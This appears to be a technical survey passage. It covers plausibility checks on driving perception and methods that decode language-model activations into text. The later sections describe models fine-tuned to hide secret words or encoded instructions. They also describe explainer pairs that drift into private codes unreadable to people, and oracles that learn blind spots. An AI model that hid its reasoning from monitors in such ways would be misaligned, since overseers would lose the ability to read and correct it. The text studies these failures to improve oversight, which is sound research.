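Deglurkar and colleagues found this pattern in a Boeing system that detects vehicles on a runway before an aircraft lands. A detector passes objects and confidences to a tracker. The simplest tracker that uses confidence converts each value $s$ directly into odds, $s/(1-s)$. Two others, Regression and Histogram, use the average and variance of the confidence over several frames. As the detector's calibration worsened, results declined most sharply for the tracker that converts confidence directly into odds.

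Using the confidence was not always an improvement over ignoring it.

| Tracker | Miss rate | False positive rate | Brightness changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 0.217 | 0.048 | 93% |
| Simple odds | 0.286 | 0.032 | 22% |
| Regression | 0.227 | 0.075 | 77% |
| Histogram | 0.204 | 0.079 | 82% |

The last column gives the share of the tested brightness range in which the miss rate stayed below a fixed limit. The Histogram tracker missed slightly fewer objects than the tracker without confidence, but it produced more false positives and tolerated less change in brightness. If poor lighting makes the detector miss a vehicle, the tracker receives no confidence value for it.

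#### A planner that uses uncertainty badly

In their driving system, a forecaster predicts the path of the nearest road user and passes an uncertainty $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 to the planner. One version of the planner should rely less on the forecast and keep to its lane when $\sigma$ is high. Leaving out the fixed weights, it minimises

$$\sigma\,(C_{\text{collision}} + C_{\text{goal}}) + \frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,(C_{\text{lane}} + C_{\text{effort}}).$$

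The planner chose the best paths in most conditions when $\sigma$ was about 0.5, whether or not the forecast was accurate. This is because only the ratio of the two weights affects which path the planner chooses, and this ratio is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. It peaks at $\sigma = 0.5$ and falls to zero when $\sigma$ is 0 or 1, so a forecaster that is correctly certain makes the planner ignore collisions. Better calibration of $\sigma$ would not fix this, so the builder has to change the formula.

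The uncertainty measure and the planner also have to suit each other. Another version of the planner multiplies the collision cost by $e^{a\sigma}$, where $a$ is a positive constant, so it keeps a greater distance when the forecast is uncertain. Deglurkar and colleagues tried it with two measures, the spread of the most likely forecast and the uncertainty about which of several forecasts is right. The table gives average costs relative to a planner that knew the road user's true future path, multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

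| Uncertainty measure | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread of the most likely forecast | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Uncertainty between forecasts | 2.90 | −2.63 |

The second measure kept the car further from other road users but made its overall driving worse than using no uncertainty estimate. Neither measure is better in general, and testing only the forecaster's calibration would not have revealed this trade-off.

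#### Letting the next module learn to use uncertainty

A builder can avoid hand-written formulas by training the next module with the uncertainty as an extra input. Sun and colleagues did this by passing their two-head map uncertainties to two trajectory predictors, HiVT and DenseTNT. They compared the results with those of an earlier uncertainty method across four map networks.

HiVT improved with all four map networks. In the best case, its miss rate, the share of predictions that end more than 2 m from the true position, fell from 7.3% to 5.7%. DenseTNT's average error also fell with all four, but its miss rate rose with two, in one case from 39.1% to 42.3%. With another map network, DenseTNT's miss rate rose from 35.4% without uncertainty to 42.9% with position uncertainty alone.

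Part of the gains may come from the average of the two heads' class probabilities, which the predictors received along with the uncertainty values and which may be more accurate than either head's own. To isolate the effect of the uncertainty values, a tester could shuffle them between scenes, keep the average unchanged, retrain the predictor and check whether the improvement disappears.

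## Checking decoded content for plausibility

A plausibility test is a rule that decoded content must satisfy whatever the true answer is. If a decoder outputs two overlapping cars, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows where the cars really are. Unlike a failure probe, the test also needs no recorded failures. Any output that breaks a correct rule contains an error, but an output can satisfy the rule and still be wrong.

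*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts external monitors by whether they analyse a network's input, its internal representation or its output. Plausibility tests analyse output, so a tester needs to decode a latent before applying one to it. If the decoded content fails the test, the fault may lie in the latent or in the decoder. With a post-hoc decoder, the next module may be unaffected, because it never receives the decoded content.

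### Kinds of rule

| Kind | Example | Common cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Range and size | A pedestrian is between 0.5 and 2.3 m tall | Someone carrying a child on their shoulders |
| Motion | A pedestrian moves no faster than 13 m/s | Noise in the decoded positions |
| Geometry | Vehicles don't overlap, and objects stand on the ground | A car on a transporter, or a hill |
| Agreement between sources | Camera and laser scanner detect the same nearby objects | Measurements taken at different moments |
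| Agreement over time | The decoded prediction matches the next decoded observation | A pedestrian who suddenly turns back |

Geometric rules are useful because a network's outputs aren't guaranteed to be geometrically possible. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that a network can be highly confident in an output that violates physical laws, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

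To check for floating, suppose a camera is 1.5 m above a flat road and a pedestrian's feet appear 8.5° below the horizon. If the feet are on the ground, their distance is

$$d = \frac{1.5}{\tan 8.5^\circ} \approx 10 \text{ m}.$$

If the decoder outputs 5 m, the feet would be 0.75 m above a flat road. But if the road ahead of the car rises by 5%, feet seen at the same angle are only 7.5 m away, so the rule needs either a map of the slope or a wide margin.

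*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the outputs of a car's two perception networks, one for camera images and one for laser scans. Each network outputs a list of objects with their class, size, distance and time of measurement. The monitor uses the car's speed, steering angle and braking to compute a region of interest, ignores objects outside it, and checks whether the two lists agree within set limits. If they don't, the car switches to a fallback response.

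Those limits have to allow for the delay between the sensors' measurements. If the car approaches an object at 15 m/s and one sensor measures 50 milliseconds after the other, the two distances differ by 0.75 m even if both are correct. Aslam and colleagues evaluated the monitor qualitatively on a model car in a laboratory. Their evaluation shows that the design can work, but it doesn't establish how often the monitor misses errors or raises false alarms.

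### A motion check

Suppose a decoder puts a pedestrian 40 m ahead and, 0.1 s later, 31 m ahead. The implied closing speed is

$$\frac{40 - 31}{0.1} = 90 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the car is driving at 15 m/s, its motion accounts for 1.5 m of the 9 m, so the pedestrian would have to be running at 75 m/s. Either at least one of the two positions is wrong or the tracker has treated two people as one, but this check can't determine which error occurred.

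A tester can't simply set the limit at a sprinter's 13 m/s, because small position errors produce large speed errors. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the frames are $\Delta t$ apart, the standard deviation of the speed is

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ m and $\Delta t = 0.1$ s, the noise in a speed computed from neighbouring frames is 7.1 m/s, so someone standing still will often seem to be running. Comparing positions a full second apart reduces the noise to 0.7 m/s but delays the alarm. A limit on acceleration is even harder to use between neighbouring frames, because estimating acceleration takes three positions and the noise in the estimate is $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$, or about 122 m/s² here, more than ten times the acceleration of gravity.

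### False alarms, thresholds and persistence

A check that runs on every frame needs a very low false-alarm rate. At 10 frames a second and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the number of false alarms is

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.001 = 36 \text{ per hour}.$$

Most alarms will then be false if real errors are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains an error of the kind the rule can detect, and the rule catches 90% of them. It would raise about 3 correct alarms an hour alongside the 36 false ones, so only 8% of alarms would be correct, and a car that braked hard at every alarm would itself be dangerous.

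The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. With Gaussian noise, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a margin of 3.1 standard deviations. A margin of four standard deviations gives about one false alarm an hour, and five gives about one every 100 hours. For the pedestrian, a margin of five standard deviations raises the limit from 13 to about 48 m/s. The jump of 9 m still triggers the alarm, but a jump of 4 m no longer does.

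Decoders usually make more large errors than a Gaussian distribution predicts, so testers should measure the false-alarm rate on recorded drives. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours, a tester needs about 300 hours of recordings with no false alarms.

The other remedy, persistence, is to raise an alarm only if the rule is broken in several frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three frames would reduce 36 an hour to about one in 28,000 hours. But whatever causes a decoding error in one frame, such as a reflection, is often still there in the next. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 36 affected frames form about 18 runs an hour, and a quarter of those last at least three frames, which leaves about 4.5 false alarms an hour.

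A check for persistent errors also needs a suitable reference. If the pedestrian's decoded position jumps from 40 m to 31 m and stays there, only one pair of neighbouring frames exceeds the speed limit, so a rule that requires three such pairs would never trigger. The check should instead compare each new position with the path predicted from the positions before the jump.

How long a check can wait for more frames depends on what happens downstream. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a stopped car ahead and a tracker that drops an object after 9 missed detections in a row. They calculate that 5 more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second, the 14 misses take 1.4 s. Waiting for a third frame uses 0.2 s of that, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

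### Two run-time methods and their results

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor from fuzzy rules, which apply to a degree instead of being simply true or false. Its inputs are the weather, type of road, time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. The monitor therefore tests whether the conditions are ones in which an object detector usually works, not whether the detected objects make sense. It groups similar training examples around a typical case $p$ and computes how well new conditions $o$ fit the group:

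$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \|o - p\|^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The value is 1 for an exact match and 0.5 at a distance of $\sigma$. Each group has a readable rule that predicts whether the detector will miss an object. Training on 6,127 street images produced ten groups, two of which had rules that predicted misses. One of these two groups covered dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights.

Salvi and colleagues excluded those two groups from the permitted driving conditions and tested the monitor on the remaining 2,300 or so validation images. They measured safety gain, the share of images in which the monitor correctly raised an alarm, and availability cost, the share in which it raised a false alarm. They counted a miss as hazardous if the object was in the region directly relevant to the car.

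| Monitor | Gain, all misses | Cost, all misses | Gain, hazardous misses | Cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.48% | 76.9% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 20.6% | 0.11% | 39.6% |
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 23.6% | 0.15% | 43.1% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupts driving, but it catches few of the detector's misses. Salvi and colleagues conclude that it increases safety while preserving availability, but the table supports only the claim about availability. They attribute the small safety gain to having already excluded the bad conditions. But the detector still missed something in about 40% of the remaining images, and the monitor caught only about 4% of those cases.

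Hazardous misses occurred in only about 11 images, too few to estimate a detection rate. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them. The neural network caught most of them, but it raised an alarm in about three-quarters of all images. Caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total for every monitor, but across all misses, hazardous or not, that total ranges from 40% to 47%. Small differences between the monitors are therefore unreliable.

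In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) correct the perception output instead of raising an alarm. In their simulated cruise control, two networks estimate the distance to the car ahead and the controlled car's position and angle in its lane. They recorded 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states in varied weather, and trained another network to output a set of possible true states for a given estimate. The controller acts on the most dangerous state in this set. For example, if the estimated distance is 30 m but the true distance could be from 22 to 34 m, the controller acts as if it were 22 m.

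The tests covered 54 combinations of track, weather and controller. All were safe when the controller received true values. With the networks' estimates, only the nine combinations in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and trips took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if, among other conditions, the set always contains the true state. On test data the set contained it 91.2% of the time, and they trace all 12 remaining failures to moments when the set left it out. The controller also seems to matter, since nine of the failures involved one steering method and none involved another. Five of the six weather settings were deliberately severe, so 73% is not an estimate for ordinary driving.

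### Surprise at impossible events

With a world model, researchers can compare a prediction with what happens next. They usually do this in latent space, without a decoder, and call the prediction error "surprise". They then test whether surprise is higher for physically impossible events. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where researchers measure how long infants look at possible and impossible scenes.

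Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network trained to predict the latents of hidden parts of a video. The surprise at time $t$ is

$$S_t = \big\| p\big(f(V_{t:t+C})\big) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \big\|_1,$$

where $f$ encodes $C$ video frames, $p$ predicts the latents of the next $M$ frames, and $g$ provides the latents of the real ones. The test videos come in pairs that differ in one event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and either reappears or vanishes. The model is correct if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

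V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes, 66% on the simulated videos of GRASP and 62% on the filmed scenes of InfLevel. It did well on objects that vanish or change shape, but Garrido and colleagues found no significant advantage over untrained networks for collisions or for solid objects passing through each other. The scores are best-case results, because they chose the number of input frames that worked best for each property.

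Impossible events are easier to detect in paired videos than they would be on the road. Surprise depends on how hard a scene is to predict as well as on any impossible event, and comparing two nearly identical videos cancels out that difficulty. A car has no matching video of what should have happened, so it must compare surprise with a fixed threshold. For vanishing objects in IntPhys, average surprise was 0.57 in impossible videos and 0.56 in possible ones, with a standard deviation of more than 0.01 in each group, so no threshold could separate them well. The maximum surprise in each video worked better (0.61 against 0.58), because a brief violation has little effect on the average.

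V-JEPA's high score on IntPhys did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,416 videos that are more realistic, with moving cameras and objects that are hidden for longer. In its mid-2025 results, V-JEPA's accuracy fell to 54%. The best model tested, V-JEPA 2, reached 58%, and people scored 96%. On single videos, the predictive models were close to chance. A later experiment with a V-JEPA 2 model suggests that a model's surprise can also reflect something other than implausibility.

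In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In both cases, they made the sphere either stop at platform height or keep falling.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher surprise | Impossible, lower surprise |
| Opening | Impossible, higher surprise | Possible, lower surprise |

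Surprise was higher on average when the sphere stopped, whether or not stopping was possible. A threshold chosen on separate scenes wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the sphere landed on the platform. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on possible and impossible videos, was 53.9%. If Hristov and colleagues had tested only the opening, the balanced accuracy would have been 80.7%, and the model would have seemed to understand support.

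Surprise can also respond to harmless changes in appearance. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's surprise rose when an object jumped to a random place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared this response with the response to a colour change. In the doorway task, TwoRoom, the jump caused only 1.3 times as much surprise as the colour change in LeWorldModel, but 7.5 times as much in the paper's own model. In the block-pushing task, PushT, the ratios were 2.5 for LeWorldModel and 3.4 for the paper's model.

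An average over the whole image can also hide where the surprise occurs. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the place and time of each violation and computed surprise there separately. For one model early in training, the local and overall scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. Much of this may be noise, because the overall score was correct for 66 pairs and the local score for 71, while guessing would average 75. By the end of training, the scores agreed on about 89% of pairs. Even so, a correct overall score is weak evidence if the surprise comes from elsewhere in the image.

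A position decoder allows a more specific test, because the tester can compare the decoded prediction with the decoded next frame in metres. A jump of 3 m appears as a 3 m discrepancy, while a colour change should have little effect if the decoder is accurate for objects of either colour. But the test covers only what the decoder outputs, whereas surprise responds to the whole latent. The decoder must also work on predicted latents.

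### What the safety standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are especially relevant to cars. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification has a gap or a component doesn't perform well enough. For example, a working camera and network might miss a pedestrian. The standard gives guidance on design, verification, validation and activities while the vehicles are in use.

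ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI components in vehicles. It addresses risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and describes properties that developers can use to argue that a system is safe.

The official summaries don't mention plausibility checks or a permitted false-alarm rate, but the contents lists of earlier drafts give more detail. The 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has an annex with an example of how to define and validate an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking. The 2024 final draft of *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* has sections on restricting inadequate outputs, designing thresholds and choosing architectural measures. A developer could use plausibility checks to meet such requirements, but would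 have to justify the rules and thresholds for the particular vehicle. ISO lists both documents as due for revision.

Pavlitska and colleagues make plausibility checks on perception outputs an explicit safety goal in their risk analysis. They consider implausible outputs a fairly small safety risk but a larger security risk, because an attacker could insert objects with unrealistic shapes to mislead the planner.

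### Errors that pass the checks

The most important limit of these checks is that a wrong scene can be plausible. If perception misses a pedestrian, the decoded road is empty, which breaks no rule about size, speed or overlap. A rule that objects don't vanish in open view can help if an earlier frame contained the pedestrian, and a second sensor can help if it detects the pedestrian. If neither sensor ever detected the pedestrian, the scene breaks no rule in the table. The scene also breaks no rule if the pedestrian is decoded on the pavement but is really standing a metre away in the road.

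Comparing two decoders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each decoder misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. But if half of each decoder's misses occur because their shared encoder left out the pedestrian, both miss at least one pedestrian in 200, 50 times as often. Separate sensors and encoders reduce this overlap, though heavy fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner together.

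A decoder can also hide an implausible latent by turning it into an ordinary scene. A decoder trained only on normal traffic has never had to output a floating car, so it may put the car on the road whatever the latent contains. The inverse modules described earlier similarly filled noisy patches of an image with believable content. Ordinary processing can have the same effect. If the software deletes overlapping boxes before the overlap check, or smooths positions before the motion check, those checks will hardly ever fail.

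Testers can first run the rules on true object positions, where any alarm points to a bad rule or a bad label. They can then corrupt latents, for example by replacing one with the latent from another moment, and count how many corruptions trigger an alarm. If a corruption changes the planned path but the decoded scene still passes every rule, the checks don't cover that fault.

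## Decoding language-model activations into text

A decoded sentence, like a decoded image, can reveal content that nobody thought to probe for. But sentences are harder to score than positions in metres, and they can be wrong even when they are fluent.

Most research on such decoders concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each one. Each layer updates these vectors, called activations or hidden states, and passes them on. These activations usually stay inside one module, but researchers have applied similar decoders to the latents that an image encoder passes to a language model.

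### From an activation to a word

A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its last activation by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the activation $h^{(\ell)}$ of an earlier layer $\ell$:

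$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W h^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The most probable tokens serve as a description of the activation. The method needs no training, but it works best near the output, because earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$ for each layer:

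$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W (A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big).$$

Both lenses output single tokens, and they tend to show what the model would write next, which may differ from what the activation represents.

### Image tokens

In many models that answer questions about pictures, the image encoder outputs one vector per patch of the image. A small network, the connector, converts each vector to the size of the language model's word vectors. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model alongside the text of the question.

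Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared three ways to read visual tokens in 15 models. For nine, they trained only the connector and kept the encoder and language model frozen. The other six were published models.

| Method | What it compares the visual token with | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | The language model's input vectors for single tokens | 32% |
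| Logit lens | The rows of its output matrix | 24% |
| LatentLens | Its activations for words in complete captions | 68% |

LatentLens ran about 3 million image captions through the language model and stored activations from eight layers. To read a visual token, it found the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to the token's and returned the matching words with their captions. For a patch showing a church tower, one result was the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks.

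For one patch in an image of written text, LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word after "couch". The input vectors were also a poor comparison, because even visual tokens that had just entered the language model were most similar to text activations from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. A tester using only the logit lens would have wrongly concluded that most visual tokens have no readable content.

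The 68% figure depends on a generous standard. GPT-5 judged a token interpretable if any of the five words fitted the patch, was conceptually related to it or fitted something elsewhere in the image. Some words will pass by chance, and a tester can measure how many by showing the judge words from a different image. The rate also varied between models, from 86% for one published model to 33–35% for two larger ones. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the content they read affects the language model's answers.

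### Activation Oracles

A tester may want to ask a specific question about an activation. Pan and colleagues trained language models to answer such questions in 2024, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method to more varied training tasks. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study, the target, with a small set of extra trained weights. It works as follows:

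1. The tester runs the target on some text and records $K$ activations from one layer, for example halfway through the network.
2. The tester writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, $K$ question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, software adds one recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder, after its second layer.
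4. The oracle writes an answer.

If $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ the recorded one, the sum is

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

For example, if $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, the software adds $(6, 8)$. It would add the same vector if $v_i$ were $(30, 40)$. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of each activation, not any information that the target encodes in the activation's length. Karvonen and colleagues added the vector because overwriting $h_i$ made the activations grow too large during training.

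They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about instructions. The target has been told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle has to answer questions about its behaviour.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction. The oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

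Training took 10 hours of computing on one graphics processor for a target model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

In the main tests, the text the target had processed did not contain the answer. One test used 20 copies of a model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the target's internals. In another test, the target followed encoded instructions that it was trained not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. Methods that only prompt the target did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

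The oracle could also identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, from the difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It did about as well as a specialised method that needed tuning for each task.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers the question it receives, so the tester must already suspect something. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, published by the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, trains two models together:

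- The verbaliser is a copy of the target. It receives an activation in place of one token's input vector and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor consists of the target's layers up to the one under study. It processes the explanation, and a trained linear map with a constant turns its last activation into an estimate of the original one.

If $t$ is the text that the verbaliser writes for activation $h$, and $R(t)$ is the reconstruction, the loss is

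$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(t)\|^2.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the $R^2$ score calculated over all the numbers in the activation together.

Training started with a warm-up. For each of many text excerpts, Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the features that matter most for predicting the next words. The verbaliser learned to write each summary from the excerpt's last activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. The warm-up gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

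Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations for each activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary regression.

#### Why the loss does not require readable text

The loss depends on the explanation only through the reconstruction. Let $\sigma$ be a secret code that swaps words, so that "dog" becomes "tax" and so on. Suppose the verbaliser writes $\sigma(t)$ instead of $t$, and the reconstructor reverses the code first. Then

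$$R'\big(\sigma(t)\big) = R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(t))\big) = R(t),$$

and the loss is the same, although the text is now nonsense to a person. What keeps the text readable is the warm-up, together with a penalty for moving too far from the verbaliser it produced. In early runs without the warm-up, some explanations became garbled while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations contained hidden codes by rewriting them after they were generated. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing did get worse during training.

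Codes did appear in a simpler setting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small verbaliser and reconstructor pairs on template stories with exactly known contents. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Reversing a claim in the coded parts of the explanations worsened the reconstruction in 53–89% of cases. With a separately trained reconstructor, the figure fell to 8–23%, while true claims still affected the result. The false wording was therefore a convention between the two models trained together.

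### From a Russian reply to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to find out why.

The researchers began with a transcript in which the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The decoded explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions started before the word "vodka", so that word could not have caused them. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

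Next, they counted language names in the explanations for five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each transcript, the name of the reply's language appeared in the explanations long before the reply. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbaliser was not simply mentioning foreign languages often.

The early references had no plausible source in the prompts, which suggested a fault in training. If someone had translated a non-English prompt into English but left the response in the original language, training on the pair would reward the model for guessing the user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

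The hypothesis came from the decoded text, but the best evidence for it was in the training data. The language counts alone don't show whether the activations represent the user's background or a plan to reply in Russian. The most direct test of the cause would be to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether decoded content affects what the target writes. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins with a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this explanation, then computed

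$$\Delta = R(t_{\text{edited}}) - R(t_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

The subtraction removes any reconstruction error that the two texts share, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" appearing about equally often as the new rhyme. Some of the other completions were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

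Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the added vector might make that word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector, odd numbers became more common than with a random vector. The edit named no number, so it must have worked less directly than by making a word it contained more likely. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

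A successful edit supports only the edited claim, and other claims in the same explanation may still be false. The explanation for the rabbit couplet, for example, also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

### Invented details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models produce such inventions. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text that the target model had processed. In another test, the language model saw only the explanation and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options.

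| Target | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One source text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but included the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Someone could use this explanation to pick the right continuation, but not to find out the name.

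The percentages in the last column overstate how often the explanations misdescribe the activation, because a claim about what the target is about to write may be correct even though the earlier text doesn't support it.

It is unclear whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as their Claude autoencoders trained. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). These results don't directly contradict each other, because the index also counts writing defects and the models differ.

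#### Why reconstruction tolerates false details

Dingeto tested individual claims in the released Qwen autoencoder's explanations by replacing one at a time with a false alternative. The original explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims detectably affected that score when replaced. The test is insensitive, since a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only 7% or 8%. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved the score and hiding their content words destroyed it, so the score depends mostly on their general meaning.

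Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, which it can do without describing the activation correctly. Suppose the verbaliser mentions King Jungjong whenever the input concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to associate his name with the dynasty and reconstruct the activation well, even if the input mentions no king. Similarly, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a related decoder by Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying those activations.

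The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Let the activation $h$ and the reconstruction $u$ both have length 1, as in the released autoencoders, and let $\mu$ be the average of all activations that fit the explanation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - u\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u^\top\mu \;\ge\; 2 - 2\|\mu\|.$$

In an example by Lek and colleagues, the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The correct explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the lowest possible loss is 2 with or without the explanation.

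Flow-NLA replaces the reconstructor with a diffusion model that uses the explanation to remove noise from a corrupted activation. If the corrupted activation lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" in the explanation helps the model recover "right". On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims. Its loss still doesn't check claims against the source text, so it can reward false ones too.

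### A blind spot created by fine-tuning

Retraining an oracle after its target model changes can backfire, although refitting a probe in that situation is normally good practice. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations.

The effect was clearest for targets that gave hints and had been fine-tuned only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a target with a different hidden word did so in 71%, and those trained on a target with the same hidden word in only 35%. The oracle trained on the target that hid "leaf" had become bad at reporting "leaf" in particular. When one target hid both "leaf" and "moon", this oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability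 than "leaf". Differences were smaller for targets that had learned to refuse questions about the word.

The information was still present in the oracle's own late activations, where a linear probe could identify the hidden word. Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle made the correct word more probable again, which suggests that the oracle goes wrong when it turns the information into an answer.

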